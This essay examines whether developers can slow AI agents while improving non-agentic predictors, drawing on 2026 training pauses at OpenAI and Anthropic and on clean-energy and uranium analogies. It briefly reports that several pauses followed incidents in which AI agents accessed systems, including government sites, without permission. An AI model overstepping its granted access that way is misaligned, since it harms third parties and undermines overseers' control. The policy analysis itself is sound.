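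In December 2024 Brandes, who had argued the year before for building on existing language models, called for a limit on reinforcement learning (RL). He accepted RL from human feedback because he thought it mostly made models more helpful without adding much ability. He objected to rewarding models for solving complex problems, which he called open-ended RL. In his view this encourages planning and strategic thinking, and weakens the connection between a model's written reasoning and how it reaches its answers. He still considered it relatively safe to give a model tools and run it in a loop if it had not had this training.

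One argument for the opposite policy is that, if readable reasoning makes a system safer, developers should reach a given level of ability with more RL and smaller base models. Brandes objected that the priority should be to stay below a dangerous level of ability, and that people should compare ways of reaching a level only after deciding that it is safe.

Developers did the opposite of what Brandes advised. DeepSeek published R1 the next month, OpenAI built a research agent from o3, and by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than its systems could vet them. After gains as large as R1-Zero's, any of the three companies would have fallen far behind by following the advice, even in question answering.

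A narrower rule, covering only RL on agent tasks, would have held back non-agentic AI less, but it would still have allowed RL on code repair, which alone can improve a later agent, as it did for Nvidia. Brandes's rule would prevent this, though it would also mean giving up much better answers to difficult questions.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their development. Three of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents accessed systems without permission. The companies wanted to improve security and alignment, not to advance predictors, but their choices show which parts of development they could stop separately.

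| Pause | What stopped | What is known about other work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks; its largest planned RL run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations continued under stricter controls |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, for several weeks | The pause did not cover lower-risk environments |
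| OpenAI, September | RL and internal use of its most advanced models, for 11 days | OpenAI tested its security with teams of agents |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Anthropic kept working on safety and security, and released models that month |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in summer, the company stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work item by item and allowed some of it to resume. It prioritized safety and alignment research when moving work to more secure systems. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had restarted the large RL run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

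OpenAI could therefore identify the work that involved acting on computers and stop much of it without closing the whole company. This supports the idea that agent training has its own inputs, which developers can control. Anthropic could be even more selective by pausing individual RL environments. By the end of August, most of its RL had resumed, while some high-risk environments were awaiting human review.

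It is therefore practical to apply a rule about agent training to environments, because a company can list them, inspect them and refuse to use one until it passes. Such a rule can still fail if people misjudge the results. During Anthropic's earlier checks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use. Anthropic was looking for risky or broken environments, but an inspector who wanted to slow agents would also have to reject ones that worked well.

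Neither company reported stopping pretraining in the summer. If pretraining continued, the pauses delayed agents by a few weeks while base models kept improving. When RL resumed, developers could apply it to a better base model, which would make up some of the lost time. A pause can extend a predictor's lead by about the length of the pause, but a very long one would build up an overhang.

The new safeguards will last longer than the pauses. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL and evaluations that use tools with its more capable models, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run them. If running the model accounts for 70% of the computing power in a training step, monitoring increases the step's total by about 14%. A pure predictor would avoid this overhead, so the monitoring slightly favours non-agentic work. But if the cost of running models falls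 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for one test, the decline would offset a 20% increase in less than four weeks.

The September pause was harder to confine to agents. It was the second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's announcement that it was pausing training, evaluation and inference with tool use, "defined broadly", for its most capable models. But OpenAI later said it had restarted RL training and internal inference in general on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Perhaps the pause became wider than planned, or perhaps nearly all RL on these models now involves tools. Either would suggest that OpenAI finds it hard to stop agent training without stopping other RL. The two descriptions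 could also differ because of loose wording.

*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had blocked internet access when training resumed. The block makes it harder to train agents on live websites, but they can still practise on copies of websites or in a text simulator. It does not affect the use of base models in agents.

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model had behaved in safety tests. Press reports indicated that the company would reuse the underlying base model. If so, OpenAI lost the later training but kept the base model, the most expensive part that agents and non-agentic models share, and could build another agent from it. A safety problem in an agent may therefore do little to slow progress from pretraining.

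Anthropic's November delay was the only one of these pauses that applied to pretraining, the shared stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

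A six-week delay to pretraining holds back a future chatbot and a future agent by about the same amount. It gives people more time to prepare for both, but doesn't lengthen the predictor's lead over the agent. It also doesn't immediately affect agents built from older base models. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November while holding back some newer models from general release.

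Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date and will decide when it is ready. The critic concedes that the delay was probably real. Anthropic had already mentioned it in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Even so, outsiders can't use the delay to measure spillover without knowing how Anthropic used the staff and chips instead.

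Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company trained such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would cover about 12% of the time and a 90-day wait about 75%. The company could use its previous model during the wait, and safety research is exempt. The rule slows agents' contribution to AI research, but it does not stop better predictors from becoming better agents.

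### Lessons from clean energy

Governments have more experience of trying to speed up clean energy research without speeding up fossil fuels. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, studied this with a model in which researchers choose between clean and dirty technology. Each technology improves according to

Aⱼ(t) = (1 + γ × ηⱼ × sⱼ) × Aⱼ(t − 1),

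where j is either clean or dirty, A is the quality of the technology, s is the share of researchers working on it, η is their chance of success and γ is the size of each improvement. Researchers prefer the more profitable field. If dirty technology starts well ahead, they keep improving it and clean technology never catches up.

The main result is that a temporary combination of taxes on pollution and subsidies for clean research can move researchers to clean technology, if clean energy is a good enough substitute for dirty energy. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, it attracts researchers without further help. Acting early is cheaper because dirty technology pulls further ahead during a delay.

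This result depends on the equation's assumption that research on clean technology improves only clean technology. Suppose dirty technology starts out twice as good, and subsidies move all researchers to clean technology, which then improves by 10% a year. If none of that improvement carries over to dirty technology, clean technology catches up in about seven years. If half carries over, dirty technology improves by 5% a year, and catching up takes about 15 years. If all of it carries over, clean technology never catches up. With a general language model, nearly all of each improvement could carry over to agents.

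How readily customers switch between two technologies matters even when no knowledge carries over from one to the other. In the model, cheaper clean energy makes the whole economy grow, which raises demand for every kind of energy. Unless customers switch readily, they end up using more dirty energy too, and a temporary subsidy for clean energy is not enough to prevent this. Predictors can replace agents for customers who only want an answer, but better predictors can increase other customers' demand for agents.

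Patents offer a way to measure knowledge spillovers because each one lists earlier inventions it builds on. *Knowledge Spillovers from Clean and Dirty Technologies* (Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen, 2014) compared clean and dirty inventions in energy production and transport, and found that later patents cited the clean ones 43% more often on average. This supports subsidies for clean research, because more of its benefits go to other inventors. But the figure counts citations from all kinds of patents, so it doesn't show how much clean research helped dirty technology. A battery patent may help the makers of phones and electric cars without helping anyone burn coal. Likewise, a count of all citations to a predictor project wouldn't show how much of its benefit goes to agents, which one would need to know to judge the project.

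*Differential Technology Development* (Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) extended Bostrom's principle by considering how technologies affect one another's risks. It recommended delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it: safety technologies, defensive technologies and safer substitutes. Scientist AI could be a substitute for agents, or a safety technology if used as a guardrail for them. These roles conflict to some extent, because a good guardrail makes agents less risky to use, which gives customers less reason to choose a substitute.

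The principle also faces a difficulty that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they can't see the harm until change has become slow and expensive. In 2017 few people could have foreseen the transformer's use in coding agents. Anyone who sorts AI research into helpful and harmful kinds in advance will sometimes fail to foresee such uses.

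The comparison with clean energy fails because a better base model can be used directly in an agent, whereas a better solar panel can't be installed in a coal plant to make it burn more coal.

Uranium enrichment is a closer comparison. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel typically contains 3% to 5%, and weapons uranium about 90%. Yet enriching uranium to 4% takes roughly two thirds of the work of producing weapons uranium, because most of the effort goes into the early stages. Governments therefore inspect enrichment plants and sell fuel to countries without them, much as an AI company can sell answers without handing over its model. But a thief can copy stolen model weights any number of times, whereas fuel is heavy and a reactor uses it up.
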